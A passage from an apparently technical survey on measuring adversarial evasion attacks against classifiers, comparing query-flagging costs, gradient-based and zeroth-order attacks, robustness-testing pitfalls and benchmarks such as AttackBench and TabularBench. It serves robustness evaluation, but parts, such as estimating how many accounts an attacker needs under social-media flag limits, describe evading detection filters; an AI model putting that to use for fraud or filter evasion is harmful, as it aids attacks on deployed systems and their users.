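where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged is the number of flagged ones, c₀ is the basic cost of a query and c_flagged is the additional cost of being flagged. The additional cost may be a suspended account or a blocked card.

One study measured how many queries label-only attacks needed to reach a given distance on ImageNet photographs. At least half of each attack's queries were flagged. The Boundary Attack made 4,555 queries, 84% of them flagged, while the OPT attack made 9,731, 51% of them flagged. The Boundary Attack therefore made 53% fewer queries in total but only 23% fewer flagged ones.

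Their test on the commercial filter shows that the preferable attack can depend on the added cost of a flagged query. RayS made 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while a version designed to avoid detection made 311, of which 79 were flagged. If flagged queries cost nothing extra, RayS has the lower total cost. The modified version has the lower total cost once each flag adds more than about 0.92 times the basic cost of a query.

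On social media, the additional cost is probably much higher. Facebook restricts an account for a day after seven violations but allows users to upload 1,000 photos to an album. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from such policies that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. If each account could make seven flagged queries, RayS would need 25 accounts and the other version 12. The exact costs are hard to know and differ between systems, so the researchers recommend reporting both Q_total and Q_flagged so that readers can apply their own costs.

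*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) treats less extreme cases, in which the attacker has to balance flagged and unflagged queries and can't simply avoid the flagged ones.

For attacks that use scores, such as ZOO and MOEVA, the total number of queries and the number flagged are often almost the same. Debenedetti and colleagues note that these attacks usually start from the original input, so their queries stay in the class that the attacker wants to escape. A fraudster using such an attack would have one transaction after another declined until the first success. A transfer attack makes no flagged queries while it computes gradients on its substitute model, but if the attacker has to query the target to label the substitute's training data, some of those queries will be flagged.

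### What it means if the zeroth-order attack wins

A white-box tester can run any zeroth-order attack, because full access includes the outputs. The strongest white-box attack is therefore at least as strong as the strongest zeroth-order attack within the same limits. If a zeroth-order attack beats a gradient-based one, the gradient-based attack is missing evasions, and its result overstates the model's robustness. The cause may be gradient masking, poor tuning or bad handling of the constraints. With discrete inputs, correct gradients may also rank whole swaps in the wrong order, as in the two-feature example.

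A tester can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time:

1. Try more steps, other step sizes and more random starts. If success rises considerably, the attack was badly tuned.
2. Remove the validity rules. If the attack now succeeds, its handling of the rules is the likely problem.
3. Remove the distance limit as well. An attack that still fails is either faulty or has uninformative gradients. AttackBench includes a test without a distance limit to detect attacks that are not working properly.
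4. Compare the gradient's predictions with measured changes in the loss, first for tiny steps and then for whole swaps. Slopes that are zero almost everywhere suggest masking. If the predictions are right for tiny steps and wrong for swaps, the gradient is correct but the steps are too large for it.

In the σ-zero study, Cinà and colleagues attacked a hardened CIFAR-10 classifier, changing at most 24 of each image's 3,072 values. Each attack could make 2,000 passes, enough for 1,000 gradient steps or 2,000 queries. PGD-ℓ0, a version of PGD for this kind of limit, succeeded on 38.2% of images, while the random search Sparse-RS succeeded on 72.5%. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, the gradient-based attack did much worse despite being allowed 50% more computation.

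Gradient masking can't be the main explanation, because σ-zero also uses gradients and succeeded on 77.1% of images against the same model. PGD-ℓ0 probably handled the limit on changed values badly. When the limit rose to 100 values, it trailed Sparse-RS by 7 percentage points instead of 34. On another hardened model, PGD-ℓ0 was slightly ahead at that limit, with 67.5% against 63.3%. A tester who ran only PGD-ℓ0 with 24 changes would have concluded that the first model withstood the attack on 62% of images, when the true figure was at most 23%.

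A model may not be robust even if both kinds of attack fail. TabularBench includes a malware dataset with 24,222 features, on which CAA lowered the accuracy of five networks by at most two percentage points. Simonetto and colleagues call these models completely robust and leave the dataset out of their later tests of defences. But MOEVA's standard limit of 10,000 queries allowed less than one query for every two features. On the botnet data, a network that looked robust at this limit had no robustness left when the search ran ten times as long.

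Two attacks can also fail because of the same mistake in the setup, such as a distance limit that rules out every category swap, a wrong threshold, or constraints stricter than the real ones. Running a third attack under the same conditions would not reveal the mistake.

When inputs are discrete, a tester can prove robustness within narrow limits. For the German Credit application with four fixed features and an unchanged loan amount, there are 110 inputs with one changed feature and about 3,600 with two. A tester can query them all. If the model classifies every valid one correctly, no evasion with one or two such changes exists for that application. This result does not cover more than two changes or other applicants.

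### What published studies measure

Studies of attacks on tabular models rarely meet these conditions. Dyrmishi and colleagues searched for papers until March 2025 and reviewed 53, which propose 61 attacks. All 53 measure how often the attack succeeds. Only 18 consider efficiency, usually by reporting running time, and 24 don't mention it. They name two studies that report both query counts and running time, including Bao and colleagues' paper on FEAT. They found no standard measure of efficiency.

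Validity gets more attention, with 44 of the 53 papers considering it in some form. Types and ranges appear in 38 papers, fixed features in 33 and relationships between features in 28, but only 13 papers cover all three. A success rate from one of the other 40 may therefore include inputs that a stricter test would reject.

Differences in data and models also make attacks harder to compare. The papers use 61 datasets, 32 of which appear in only one study. Twelve papers test on only one dataset, and 19 test their attack against at least one defence. Comparing two attacks therefore usually means rerunning both, but only 21 of the 61 attacks have public code. The tester has to reimplement the rest from their descriptions.

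AttackBench shows that this is risky even with well-known attacks. Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors in existing code, including some that stop an attack from finishing. They also found implementations of the Carlini–Wagner attack that make two backward passes per step when only one is needed. AttackBench limits the effect of such differences by placing a counter around the model, which records every forward and backward pass and stops the attack when the budget is used up. It also returns the best result found during the run, while many existing implementations return the last one. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses the same framework to choose attacks for robustness tests.

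Neither AttackBench nor TabularBench compares the two kinds of attack on discrete inputs. AttackBench compares attacks under equal budgets, but only gradient-based attacks on images. It describes plans to add attacks without gradients and says that its method could be adapted to other fields, such as malware detection. TabularBench has suitable data, with written rules for five tasks and more than 200 trained models, but it compares models and defences, using CAA as the standard attack. Combining TabularBench's data and rules with AttackBench's pass counter would provide most of what a fair comparison on discrete inputs needs.
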